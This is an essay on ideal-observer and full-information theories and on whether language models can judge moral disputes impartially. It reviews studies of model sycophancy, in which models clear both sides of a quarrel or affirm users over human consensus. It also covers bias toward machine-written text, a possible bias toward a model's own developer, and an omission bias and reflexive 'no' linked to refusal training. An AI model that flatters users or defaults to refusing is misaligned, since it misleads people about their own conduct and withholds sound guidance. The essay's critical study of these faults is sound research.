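More runs don't help if the views stay in the same proportions. With a hundred runs of each persona, every vote would be 200 to 100. Campbell's point system doesn't help either, because each life wins once and loses once, so all three finish with two points. He designed the system for a single judge who can't tell similar lives apart, whereas these personas give confident rankings.

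Ruth could get a winner by holding the votes in sequence, but whoever set the order would choose which life won. If A meets B first, A wins and then loses to C. If B meets C first, B wins and then loses to A. If C meets A first, C wins and then loses to B. In each case, the life left out of the first vote wins.

She could also ask each persona to score the lives from 0 to 10 and add up the scores. Suppose the Ruth who settled gives A 10, B 5 and C 0. The Ruth who stayed gives B 10, C 9 and A 0. The Ruth who came back gives C 10, A 2 and B 0. C wins with 19 points, against 15 for B and 12 for A. But if the Ruth who stayed had given C 1 instead of 9, she would still rank the lives in the same order, and B would win with 15 points, against 12 for A and 11 for C. The result depends on whether a 9 from one persona means as much as a 9 from another, and only someone who knew both lives from the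 inside could check that.

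## How impartial and consistent are current models?

Firth's ideal observer has to be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. These qualities are easier to test than vivid imagination, because the researcher doesn't need to know the right verdict. She can change a detail that should make no difference and see whether the model's verdict changes. If it does, at least one of the two verdicts must differ from the ideal observer's. But a model can also give the same wrong verdict both times, and one that blamed everybody in every case would pass every test of this kind.

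### Close relationships

A model is disinterested if its verdicts stay the same when the people in a case swap roles. It can still take relationships into account. The principle that people owe more to their own parents than to strangers doesn't refer to any particular person, so Firth's observer could accept it and still be impartial.

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (April 2026) tests how a witness's relationship to a culprit affects models' answers about reporting a crime. In each prompt, someone witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary. The crime ranges from minor to critical, and the culprit is a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative of the witness. The researchers asked six models from 2024 and 2025 whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether they would report it themselves.

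All six models nearly always answered that reporting the crime is right. For a typical combination of crime and relationship to the culprit, each gave that answer to more than 90% of the prompts, and the relationship made little difference. The models predicted that people would report only about half the time, and less often when the culprit was a friend or relative. Their answers about what they would do themselves were close to their answers about what is right.

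The paper treats this gap as an inconsistency. But whether people report their brothers and whether they should are different questions, and an approximate ideal judge has to be able to answer them differently. The models' treatment of loyalty is more worrying. Their reasons featured words such as "loyalty" and "betraying" more prominently when they predicted what people would do than when they judged what was right. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview by an academic group, describes a similar leaning in older models. In a 2024 study by Yuan and colleagues, 20 models favoured truth over loyalty about 93% of the time. Firth's observer may not feel loyal to anyone, but he can approve of loyalty in others. He might be less willing than these models to say that a woman should report her brother for a minor theft.

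The study's human baseline is small. Four people judged 80 of the cases, and all four agreed on 61% of them. They judged whether the witness *should* report the crime, so their answers can't show whether the models correctly predicted what people *do*. The study also can't show whether the models were disinterested, because the culprit was close to the witness and never to the model.

### Both sides of one dispute

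A model is more likely to favour its user than anyone else. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the person asking, is a clear form of partiality. If Ruth and Martin each describe their quarrel to a sycophantic model, it will tell each of them that they are in the right.

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues 2026; first released in 2025) tested for this directly. It took 1,591 posts from the Reddit forum that Russo and colleagues also used, all by people whom commenters had judged not at fault. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, retold each story from the other person's point of view. The researchers then gave both versions to eleven models, which had to judge the narrator either at fault or not at fault. On average, the models judged both narrators not at fault in 48% of the disputes.

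Cheng and colleagues did not test their assumption that people would back only one side in each dispute. Someone who read only the wrongdoer's account, retold sympathetically, might also find him not at fault. A judge who thought that neither person had done wrong would clear both without favouring anyone. The researchers made this second case less likely by choosing disputes in which the commenters had taken a side, but an ideal observer might not agree with the commenters.

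Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the test on newer models in spring 2026, using 1,000 of the pairs. They tested each pair both through the programming interface (API) that developers and most researchers use and through each company's chat website. The table shows the share of disputes in which each model cleared both sides.

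| Model | API | Chat website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

The share roughly doubled on the website for the three American models and fell by almost half for DeepSeek. Companies add instructions and other software to their websites, but the experiment could not identify which additions made the difference. Klem and Peters cite a review which found that 96% of 113 studies of sycophancy had relied mainly on APIs. Most published figures therefore describe a slightly different judge from the one Ruth would consult.

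These rates limit what Ruth can learn from a favourable verdict. Suppose exactly one person in each dispute is in the wrong, and a model always clears the one in the right. The share of disputes in which it clears both, r, is then also the share of wrongdoers it clears. If Ruth is as likely to be right as wrong before she asks, a favourable verdict raises the probability that she is right from 50% to 1/(1 + r). This is 90% for Gemini 3 Flash through the API, 69% for ChatGPT-5.3 on its website, and 55% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash through the API, which is barely higher than before she asked.

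Cheng and colleagues compared models' and people's answers to open-ended requests for advice, using GPT-4o to score both. The models validated the asker's feelings in 72% of their answers, compared with 22% for people. They avoided giving direct guidance in 84%, compared with 21%, and accepted the asker's description of the problem without challenge in 88%, compared with 60%.

Such scores are weaker evidence of partiality than they seem. *FIGS* (September 2026), which proposes a different test, objects that they count warmth as sycophancy. A model that tells Martin his exhaustion is understandable isn't taking his side if it would say something equally kind to Ruth. The automatic scorer may also flag too many replies. Klem and Peters had two people check a sample. Of the replies on which the two agreed, they judged that 30% accepted the user's description too readily, while GPT-4o flagged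 52% of the same replies.

The most useful comparison between models and people is how often each endorses what the user did. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026) reports that eleven models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On posts from a Reddit forum, the models affirmed the user in 51% of the cases where the human consensus did not. Commenters can be wrong, but they have no reason to please the poster, so they are a reasonable benchmark for bias toward the user.

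A user might try to avoid the problem by describing her quarrel as one between two strangers. Cheng and colleagues tested several remedies, including this kind of rewriting, and got mixed results.

### Narrators, identities and authorship

A model that doesn't flatter its user can still be partial, because whom it blames may depend on how the story is told. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on 2,939 scenarios, altered in eleven ways, and collected about 129,000 verdicts. Changing the narrative perspective shifted the blame even though the conflict stayed the same. The narrator didn't always benefit. In one scenario, the verdict changed 26 times, and 24 of those changes went from clearing the narrator to blaming them.

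Models may also treat users differently depending on who they seem to be. Klem and Peters cite a 2026 study by Maltbie and Raval in which models were particularly sycophantic towards users who presented themselves as Hispanic. A model that differs in this way fails Firth's test, whichever group it favours, unless the user's ethnicity is relevant to the case.

A machine judge might also favour other machines. In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito and colleagues had models choose between products, academic papers and films from descriptions, some written by people and some by language models. The models tended to choose the items that a model had described. They may have preferred a style of writing rather than machines as such, but a preference for style could still affect how a model judges a quarrel. If Ruth had a chatbot polish her account and Martin wrote his own, she might gain an advantage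 unrelated to their dispute about their mother. A model that favoured the company that built it would have a more direct conflict of interest. Researchers could test for this by replacing the company's name with a rival's in the same complaint.

### Judging without feelings

As far as anyone knows, a language model has no feelings about Ruth or Martin, and in that sense it is dispassionate. But it can still reproduce the distortions that jealousy or a grudge causes. Its training text contains many verdicts from people who were jealous, grieving or in love, and it may have learnt to give a harsh verdict after a furious account of a quarrel. The important question is therefore whether emotional material irrelevant to a case changes the model's answer. The clearest evidence that it does comes from Zhang's experiment with unrelated emotional pictures and stories, which a judge with Firth's qualities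 would have ignored.

The effect of the wording of the case itself is harder to test fairly, because emotional words often carry information. If Martin writes that he sat in the car outside their mother's house and cried, he tells the judge how hard the nights were for him, and a fully informed judge would take that into account. A fair test should therefore expect the same verdict only when the change in wording adds no information.

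A 2025 experiment suggests that models rely on morally loaded language to identify which facts matter. As MINT Lab describes it, Kilov and colleagues first gave models and people standard ethical stories from published collections. The models generally did better than people without training in ethics, and GPT-4o scored significantly higher on four of five measures of moral competence. The researchers then wrote new stories that avoided morally loaded language and placed the morally important facts among irrelevant details. Several models did significantly worse than people on these. The new stories differed from the old ones in several ways, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from the missing language. The models tested are also more than a year old, and later ones may do better.

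Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), cited by Klem and Peters, found that training models to be warmer can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. A person who grows fond of whoever is talking to him would not be dispassionate in Firth's sense. Even without feeling fondness, a model with a warm persona can give the same verdicts as such a person.

A judge with no feelings trivially meets Firth's condition that the observer be dispassionate, as a coin would. Firth meant the condition for a being whose emotions might lead him astray. A model without feelings can't be jealous, but it also has no approval or disapproval of its own to offer. If it only has to predict the observer's verdicts, the relevant question is whether other people's passions have influenced its predictions, and Zhang's result suggests that they have.

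### Asking the same question again

The simplest test of consistency is to repeat the question. Klem and Peters put each dispute to the chat websites three times, in a fresh conversation each time. In 91% of cases, a model either cleared both sides all three times or never did.

Developers can remove most of this variation by setting the temperature to zero. Ruth would then get the same answer whenever she typed the same words, but a small change in wording might still change the answer. MINT Lab reports that the best models in Yuan and colleagues' 2024 study gave consistent answers only 60–80% of the time when the researchers reworded a dilemma. In the March 2026 experiment with altered scenarios, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, the least stable verdict was that nobody was at fault, which changed in 30% of tests.

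People are inconsistent too, so a fair comparison needs a human baseline. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people and models on realistic moral dilemmas. The models had a stronger omission bias, which is a preference for doing nothing even when acting would lead to a better outcome. Most of the models also tended to answer "no", a bias the people did not share. Such a model may answer "no" both when asked whether someone should take a job and when asked whether they should turn it down. Researchers can separate the two biases by rewording a question so that "no" sometimes means acting and sometimes means doing nothing.

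In a 2024 study by Nunes and colleagues, described by MINT Lab, the general values that GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 stated predicted their moral judgements less well than people's did. The study asked people and models how much weight they gave to general values such as fairness, then asked them to judge particular acts. The general answers accounted for 17–38% of the variation in people's judgements of those acts, but only 1–10% in the models'. Both models are now very old, and the result may not hold for their successors.

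### Improving one option

Consistency can also mean that verdicts on related cases fit together. If a judge prefers A to B, and A+ is just like A but better, the judge should also prefer A+ to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar tested this in June 2026 on models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 (*Incoherent Values?*).

Each ladder consisted of seven versions of a statement describing a possible outcome, with the original as the middle rung. The three lower rungs weakened the feature that made the outcome worth choosing, and the three higher rungs strengthened it. In a ladder about Ruth's mother, the bottom rung might be hurried and resentful visits from her children, and the top rung long and affectionate ones. Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, people revised 35 of them, and GPT-5.5 checked whether the rungs were in a sensible order. One hundred ladders remained.

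The researchers compared every rung with 30 other outcomes, one at a time. A model made each comparison twenty times, ten times with each option first, and the share of times it chose the rung is the rung's win rate. Against the same alternative, the win rate should never fall as the rungs get better:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

A model that chose the rungs 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 48%, 75% and 90% of the time would fail, because it chose the fifth rung less often than the fourth. Each model produced 3,000 such series, of which 59.5% passed on average.

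When the models compared two rungs of one ladder directly, they chose the higher, better rung 97% of the time. Problems arose when they compared each rung separately with something else, as a judge must when similar cases come up on different days.

This test is strict, since one small dip in six steps is enough to fail. If the steps were independent, an average pass rate of 59.5% would mean that about one step in twelve went the wrong way, because (11/12)⁶ is about 0.59. The curves also stayed close to the right overall direction, with an average fit of 0.93 on a scale where 1 means no reversals. So a typical model has broadly sensible preferences with small inconsistencies. There is no human baseline, and people who made thousands of such choices would probably show inconsistencies too.

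A model can pass even a strict test by always preferring the alternative, however good the rung becomes, because a flat curve counts as a success. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1%, but its curves were noticeably flat, and only 58% of its series showed a statistically reliable rise. Opus 4.6 also wrote the ladders, which may have helped it.

Many recent models can reason, meaning they write out intermediate steps before they answer. The table shows how reasoning affected the share of series that passed.

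| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped every model except GLM-4.5-Hybrid, but it helped least on the topics people disagree about most. The average pass rate on outcomes concerning life and the survival of species was 68% for models with reasoning off and 89% for models with it on. It was 40% and 43% for religion, and 38% and 39% for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing contradictions in their training text.

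Value pluralists could offer a different excuse, which might explain some of the inconsistencies. If a mother's safety and a daughter's career have no common scale, neither may be better than the other, and they may not be exactly equal either. A small improvement to one then need not make it the better choice, and a judge forced to pick has no firm basis for choosing. But this would not excuse a judge who clearly preferred the career to good care and then clearly preferred mediocre care to the career. The ladders also mostly tested which outcomes a model would choose, so they don't show whether its verdicts about right and wrong are inconsistent in the same way.

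### What training has improved and what it has made worse

Some of these faults shrink with training. GLM-4.5's base model passed the ladder test in 10.1% of series, while the post-trained version with reasoning off passed in 79.5%. The comparison is rough because Ajayi and colleagues had to score the base model by a different method. The base model's curves still followed the right general direction as closely as the post-trained version's, so post-training seems to have made existing preferences more consistent.

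Larger models did not always do better. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4-Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, passed in 60% of series, slightly more than GPT-5.4 with reasoning on.

Results on sycophancy are more mixed. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) traced it through the training of three small open models with publicly released intermediate versions. On factual questions, the base models abandoned a correct answer in 59–78% of cases when the user objected, compared with 43–68% for the finished models, and the rate fell in all three families. On matters of opinion, agreement with the user rose from about 72% in the base models to 92–94% in the finished ones.

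Most of the increase on Cheng and colleagues' measures of emotional validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's description came early in post-training, when the model learns from example answers, before it learns from preferences.

| Model | Base model | After imitating examples | After learning preferences | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41% | 77% | 74% | 75% |
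| OLMo 3 7B | 53% | 84% | 88% | 87% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 48% | 75% | 74% | 74% |

Many researchers had attributed sycophancy to training on people's preferences, because people often like answers that agree with them. Cheng and colleagues found that preference datasets reward sycophancy. Yang and colleagues found the same tendency, but the models they studied were trained on between 7 and 43 times as many example answers as preference comparisons, and the example answers were about as sycophantic on average. The effects of the examples and the preferences are hard to separate, because many of the examples were written by large commercial models that had been trained on people's preferences. The sycophancy scores also count warmth, so part of the increase may come from models learning to write like a polite assistant.

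The both-sides test avoids that problem, and the newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI seem to do better on it than their predecessors. Through the API, they cleared both sides in 11–22% of disputes, compared with an average of 48% for the eleven older models. The two groups contain different models, so this is only a rough sign of progress. The improvement was much smaller on the chat websites that most people use. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which Klem and Peters ran with its reasoning switched off, did far worse through the API than the older models' average. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a five-week student project, reports less of this fault in DeepSeek R1, an older model that reasons before it answers.

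Even a nearly unanimous verdict can depend on how a model was post-trained. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* includes four versions of the open model OLMo, which differed in size and in whether the developers had trained them mainly to follow instructions or to reason. They judged it right to report the crime in 58% to 99% of cases, depending on the version.

Post-training also seems to have created some faults. Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared models with and without fine-tuning for use as chatbots, and concluded that this fine-tuning was the likely source of both the omission bias and the tendency to say no. This may be because developers teach chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, and the models learn from this to treat refusing and doing nothing as safe.

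Developers could correct the tendency to say no by training a model on pairs of questions that differ only in wording, without knowing the right answers. They couldn't correct the omission bias this way, because many philosophers think causing harm is worse than allowing it, and developers would have to take a side in that dispute before deciding how much of the preference for inaction to remove.

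## Can a judge so unlike people speak for them?

Suppose developers corrected all these faults, and a model gave the same well-informed verdict on Ruth's case whoever told the story. Ruth could still ask why the verdict should matter to her. Philosophers asked this about ideal judges long before language models existed. A being who knows everything is unlike anyone Ruth has met, so its wishes may have no authority over her, and it may look down on her. She has further reason to doubt a language model, because it isn't an improved version of her or of anyone else, and it may not approve or disapprove of anything.

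### Why Ruth should care what Ruth-Plus wants

Rosati (1995) describes full-information theories as an attempt to move people from their limited perspectives to a "bird's-eye perspective", from which they could compare whole lives. She doubts that anyone could make this comparison. She also argues that its result might not bind the person it concerns, on the premise that a person's good must connect with what that person can care about. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, explains what this connection requires. If Ruth learns that her fully informed self would want her to take the job, the news should motivate her to some degree, even if the job itself doesn't appeal to her.

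Rosati thinks the pull might be missing, because Ruth could reply that the fully informed woman isn't really her. Norlin illustrates the problem with a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor can understand how much this hurts them only by empathising with them, and will then presumably want her to stop. But if she lacks that empathy, the advisor's wish may not move her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of herself loves it.

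Railton's formula deals with part of this. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose fully informed self has learnt mathematics and loves proving theorems. If the labourer's good were whatever that self wanted for himself, it would be good for the labourer to work on a hard mathematical problem. Railton asks instead what the informed self would want his actual self to want, given his actual situation, which probably doesn't include proving theorems. This makes the advice more suitable but doesn't explain why the person should listen to it, and the tactless woman may ignore advice that suits her perfectly.

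Rosati is unsure how much her argument proves. According to Shemmer, Rosati doesn't require the ideal self to be the same person in the ordinary sense. Its views can have authority if its standpoint addresses the concerns that made people want a bird's-eye view. Ruth wants to know about her first winter because she is afraid of making a mistake she can't undo. If Ruth-Plus's advice addresses that fear, Ruth has a reason to listen, however strange Ruth-Plus has become. But Rosati adds that full information would change a personality so much that nobody could rule out repugnant traits in the new one.

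Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends full-information theories against Rosati's objection that they identify a person with her current motives, and so can't properly address the question of what kind of person to be. Beaulieu answers that a person's ideals are among her motives. If Martin loses his temper with his mother but wishes he were patient, that wish is already part of him, and his informed self would start from it. Beaulieu also argues that the changes a person would undergo in becoming fully informed are beneficial, so they don't undermine the informed self's authority.

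The second answer needs a standard of benefit. If a person's good is whatever her informed self would want for her, it is circular to argue that the informed self has authority because the changes are good for her. Beaulieu could appeal to what Loeb (1995) calls the "epistemic intuition", that motives formed with full information are improvements on motives formed without it. This is plausible when the information corrects a mistake, but less so when it changes someone's character.

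In the discussion under *Ideal advisor theories and personal CEV*, a commenter who calls himself Eliezer gives an example of such a change. A version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin was a great idea, but he doesn't want anyone to treat that as a reason to give him some. He would prefer a judge who used his current values to assess the lives he might lead, including how it would feel to have new desires and satisfy them. Anton Tupa's defence of desire-based theories makes such a judge easier to imagine. If Tupa is right that a judge can have factual knowledge of what a life is like, she can learn about addiction without becoming addicted, and so remain recognisably like the person she advises.

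But a judge who keeps Ruth's present values may also reject changes that would be good for her. Suppose Ruth would come to love the city for reasons that mean nothing to her now. A judge who dismisses the addict's love of heroin because it is new would have to dismiss Ruth's love of the city too, unless the judge had some further standard for telling good changes from bad ones. Full-information theories were meant to make such a standard unnecessary.

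A language model has never shared Ruth's motives, so it can't have the authority of a wiser version of her. But it could have the authority of a good doctor. Ruth listens to her doctor because the doctor knows things that are relevant to what she already wants.

### Pity and contempt

Sobel's advisor, who has known a nearly perfect existence and thinks the actual Ruth would be better off dead, is an extreme case. Shemmer describes a more believable one. A gay man's fully informed self has tried a heterosexual relationship and now finds his former desires disgusting. The informed self doesn't want the actual man to marry a woman, since he knows this wouldn't make him happier, but he can't bear the thought of the actual man staying as he is. He wants him at least to begin changing his desires. Railton's formula doesn't exclude this advisor, because he is considering the actual man's situation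 and has a wish about what the actual man should want.

Commenters on *Ideal advisor theories and personal CEV* offer two replies to Sobel. One attributes the harsh verdict to the human tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, typically about 2 to 2.5 times as heavily. An advisor who compares Ruth's life with its own perfect one sees an enormous loss. The remedy is to have the advisor compare Ruth's possible lives with each other instead, while keeping an accurate picture of how she would experience them. It would then see that a small improvement could bring her great joy. Another commenter thinks such an advisor would want to raise Ruth to its own level, not to end her life. That may be so, but Ruth needs advice about the options she has, which don't include perfection.

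Neither reply guarantees that the advisor wishes her well. Shemmer points out that if John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, it doesn't follow that cleaning it would be good for the neighbour. If a man's informed self wanted leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self, nobody would conclude that hard work was good for the actual man. People would suspect that the informed self wanted him to suffer. Full-information theories therefore seem to assume that people would feel goodwill towards their less informed selves. Defenders of these theories can't just add benevolence to the definition, because benevolence towards someone means wanting to promote her well-being, which is what they are trying to define. Campbell can make benevolence central to his ideal observer because he is defining moral value and can take an account of welfare from elsewhere.

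This objection seems weaker against a language model. The model has no perfect life of its own to compare with Ruth's, and developers can train it to treat users kindly without first defining what is good for them. The tests of sycophancy suggest that current models are much more likely to flatter Ruth than to despise her. However, a model can repeat other people's pity. Many people who write about lives like Jackie's are looking at a misfortune from outside, as she was at the cinema. If a model has learnt from them that such lives are hardly worth living, post-training may soften its wording without changing how it ranks those lives.

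### A judge with no original

Ruth-Plus starts as Ruth, whereas a language model starts as a predictor of what a great many people have written, and its developers then choose its persona. So the model isn't an improved version of Ruth or of anyone else. That matters a lot when the question is whether the job would be good for Ruth, but not when it is whether it would be wrong of her to go, since Firth's observer isn't an improved version of anyone either.

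A person's informed self offers three things that a stranger may lack. It has her body and temperament, so it knows how quickly her loneliness would pass. It probably wishes her well, although Shemmer complains that the theory doesn't guarantee this. It also keeps her good connected to her own motives, as Loeb wanted.

Ruth's stated values and personal history could supply some of this. A model trained on her writing, like the one Giubilini and colleagues propose, would be what *Rage against the authority machines* calls a "digital ethical twin". It could learn a good deal about her temperament, and developers could train it to be well-disposed towards her.

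But suppose another woman, Clare, has written almost exactly what Ruth has written. Ruth would settle in the city by April, whereas Clare would still be wretched the following winter. Ruth-Plus and Clare-Plus would want different things for them, because each advisor is the woman herself with more knowledge. A model given only their writing would offer both the same advice. If that advice is a prediction of what each advisor would want, it is wrong about one of the women, and more evidence might correct it. If someone claimed that the model's wishes *made* the job good or bad for Ruth, nothing in the theory would connect those wishes with her rather than with Clare.

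Shemmer asks what an informed self could reasonably want. He imagines that he is about to drink a glass of bitter lemonade, which he dislikes, because he thinks it is gin. His informed self wants him not to want it. But he wanted it a moment ago for a sensible reason, and suddenly losing that desire without explanation would be a small mental breakdown. It would be unreasonable to wish that on him to save him a nasty mouthful. The informed self could instead imagine him with all the information it has, but then it would be advising someone just like itself, and Railton wanted to keep the advisor and the person distinct.

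Shemmer therefore supposes that the man learns what his informed self, the advisor, wants for him. The advisor can reasonably want him to have a desire only if it would be rational for him to adopt it once he learns that the advisor wants this. The advisor must then be able to justify the desire to him, or at least to somebody he has good reason to trust. Advice that nobody could justify to him even in principle would be an imposition.

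He then asks when a person could trust a message supposedly sent by her informed self. She would have to believe that the sender is "me at a different time", meaning someone who developed from her or whom she developed from. She would also have to believe that the sender is fully informed, reasons well about means and ends, really has the wish, and has a justification for it that takes her autonomy into account. A message from a language model fails the first condition, since the model was never Ruth and will never become her.

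Shemmer's argument also makes that condition less important than it looks. If the glass contained petrol, the informed self could point to evidence that anyone can check and to the man's existing wish to stay alive. She has no such case for vanilla ice cream. She has tried it and loves it, but he has only ever eaten chocolate, and on Shemmer's view nothing he currently wants gives him a reason to switch. Appealing to pleasure wouldn't help, because desire-based theories are supposed to explain what pleasure is. Even if she told him that mango gives the same delight as an ice cream he once adored, nobody could verify that the two delights feel alike. Her own tastes will also keep changing, so advice based on them would never settle. She can justify only advice based on his present aims, or those he ought to have, and on publicly available information about how to achieve them.

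A language model could in principle give this kind of advice. Ruth can tell it that she wants interesting work and wants her mother to be safe. The model can then tell her which pills cause dizziness, what a carer costs and how often people in her line of work change jobs, and she or someone she trusts can check all of it. On Shemmer's restricted account, the private experience that Ruth-Plus has and the model lacks can't justify any advice.

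Shemmer thinks the restriction may conflict too sharply with our intuitions. In one example, a man in the mood for an action film goes to see the latest Bond. It is a decent action film, but watching it makes him wish for something subtler, and he has a miserable evening. He would have been better off at a good drama. But nothing he could have learned beforehand would have justified changing his plan, so the restricted account doesn't imply that the drama would have been better for him. Shemmer's other example is a bigot whose informed self spends two weeks stranded on an island with a gay man and comes to respect gay people. Most readers will think the actual bigot would be happier if he changed too. But he would conclude that the island had driven his informed self mad, and he trusts nobody who could persuade him otherwise. Shemmer leaves readers to choose between giving up the theory and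 giving up their intuitions about such cases.

A follower of Railton could also reply that the informed self's wishes track a person's good without constituting it. The informed self can then want the man to see the drama because it would be better for him, whether or not anyone could convince him of that beforehand. This reply no longer explains a person's good by her informed wishes, so the follower needs another account of what that good is. It also matters less that a language model isn't an improved version of anyone, since the model might still track the same good.

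### A judge that approves of nothing

Firth's observer has to be otherwise normal so that he has human reactions, and it is unclear whether a language model has any reactions. On Adam Smith's account of approval, as Ben-Moshe presents it, a spectator judges Martin's resentment by imagining himself in Martin's place and checking whether the resentment he then feels matches Martin's. A model that feels nothing can't make this comparison.

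Suppose the model is meant to be the ideal observer, so that "right" means it would approve and "wrong" means it would disapprove. If the model neither approves nor disapproves of anything, then nothing is right or wrong, and the theory has the absurd consequence that murder is not wrong.

One reply is that a model does react, since it writes that Ruth may go or that she ought to stay, but a base model will write either, depending on how the text begins, so the developer or the user has to decide which sentence counts. Brandt's version of the theory offers a better reply, because the reaction it requires is a preference. If a preference is only a steady disposition to choose one thing over another, models may have preferences, and Ajayi and colleagues found broadly orderly preferences in the models they tested. But Brandt also requires the judge to be otherwise normal, and a disposition that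 comes from predicting text and pleasing raters is very different from ordinary human psychology.

None of this prevents a model from predicting what an ideal judge would think, but without feelings it can't use one helpful method. When Martin wants to know what an impartial judge would think of his sister, he can imagine being that judge and notice how he feels. A model without feelings has only other people's recorded reactions, which help least in cases nobody has written about. The commenter who calls himself Eliezer had a related problem with extrapolated volition. He wanted a judge that had values about people's conscious experiences but no conscious experiences of its own, and he admitted he had no good idea how to build one.

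### Ben-Moshe's more modest judge

Ben-Moshe thinks the problem is over-idealisation. Firth gave his observer so much knowledge and imagination that the observer lost touch with human sensibilities, and it became unclear how people could know his reactions or why his decisions should bind or motivate them. In Cheng's (2026) interview, *Nir Ben-Moshe’s new book draws on Adam Smith to explore morality*, Ben-Moshe says an idealised judge has to be "accessible to most of us". His own version, built on Smith's impartial spectator, has sufficient knowledge, impartiality and sympathy, and no other virtues. How much knowledge is sufficient depends on the case. In Ruth's case, the judge would need to know her mother's medical history but not the weather on a distant planet.

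The conditions under which this judge reacts are still hypothetical, and perhaps nobody in a given society has met them. But people can construct them from their own experience of judging and being judged. Ben-Moshe explains how someone might overcome his society's prejudices. First he learns more about people whom his society doesn't treat as equals, and imagines himself in their situation. This begins to change his idea of what a fair bystander would say. He then gets better at imagining what their situation is like for them, with their history and fears rather than his. Eventually he sees their interests as equal to his own. If he repeats this with different kinds of people, he comes closer to judging as the universal spectator would.

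Ben-Moshe's example is John Newton, an English captain of slave ships who became an abolitionist. In a 1788 essay, Newton answered the claim that African parents commonly sold their children. He had lived among the people accused of this and had never heard of a case. He had often slept alone in their towns, in a house full of goods with only a mat for a door, and had felt safer than he would have in London. He also asked his readers to consider what 150 or 200 men would feel on a slave ship, when many of them had never seen the sea and feared that their captors meant to eat them. Ben-Moshe grants that Newton's conversion to Christianity may explain part of the change, and he doesn't claim that Newton reached the universal spectator's standpoint. Newton's case shows that a person can move toward that standpoint, but not how often people do.

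Even an accessible judge may fail to motivate anyone. Ben-Moshe discusses the philosopher Nick Zangwill's objection that people sometimes do what is right because it is right, and not because they want to act in ways that certain people would approve of under certain conditions. In the interview, Ben-Moshe relies on Smith's observation that most people want to be *worthy* of approval as well as to receive it. This desire gives them a reason to care about the verdict of someone informed and impartial, even if nobody they know agrees with it. The reply also partly meets Rosati's demand, because the spectator's authority comes from something people already want. The spectator would have no authority over anyone who lacked this desire, so Ben-Moshe claims only that its authority extends to nearly everyone.

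He also concedes that a complicated political decision might require more information than a human being can handle, and says that utilitarians have the same problem. A language model could help by finding and explaining the relevant facts. It could also help with Newton's first step. Martin, who has never left his home town, could ask it for accounts by people who moved away from an ailing parent and try to imagine how the choice looked to them. But if the model gave him only a verdict, that verdict would be as inaccessible to him as the verdict of Firth's observer, because nobody can retrace how the model reached it through patterns in billions of words.

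### Advice and deference

If a model's verdicts were usually right, Ruth and Martin might stop thinking about such questions themselves and do whatever it recommended. Cosmos Institute's *The Artificial Spectator*, an essay on Smith and AI, warns against this, but first fairly states the case for deferring to the model. People care more about one identifiable victim than about thousands of others, discount future generations, and fail to live up to their own preferences. If a machine reliably did better, ignoring it would start to look negligent.

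The essay replies that Smith's spectator has to stay inside the person. Philosophers from Kant to Rawls also asked people to judge from a standpoint beyond their own, but the person choosing had to imagine it herself. A machine's standpoint is outside her and comes with a finished judgement. She asks what ChatGPT says she should do, rather than how her conduct would look to an impartial observer. The essayist is happy for AI to explain to a four-year-old why the sea is salty. But if the child asks why he can't take a toy from a friend who has two, the essayist thinks a parent should struggle through an answer, because both of them learn from the attempt. People who hand over too many such questions may end up able to "receive moral judgments" but unable to make them.

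The essay has no measurements to support this prediction. Smith's account also leaves more room for outside opinions than the essay suggests, since the spectator in a person's head develops from the reactions of actual bystanders. A model could be one more bystander, whose comments Martin weighs along with everyone else's. It would be a poor one if it always took his side, because people discover their faults by meeting disapproval.

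*Rage against the authority machines*, by Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, gives a more exact account of what is wrong with deference. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining and she takes his word for it, she defers to him. If he points at the window and she looks, he has inspired her to find out for herself. Either way she knows that it is raining, but only in the first case does her knowledge depend on his being trustworthy. Landes and colleagues think that artificial moral advisors should work like the pointing finger, and they give three reasons, which they take from other philosophers:

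- **Understanding.** Someone who knows only that an act is wrong can't work out what to do in the next case, which may be slightly different. She has to grasp why it is wrong, and nobody can do that for her.
- **Duty to others.** People work out their moral standards together and correct each other's mistakes. Someone who merely obeys an authority leaves this work to everybody else, and has no protection if the authority is wrong.
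- **Character.** Virtues need practice. A person who becomes a vegan only because a philosopher told her to does not yet see what is wrong with eating meat.

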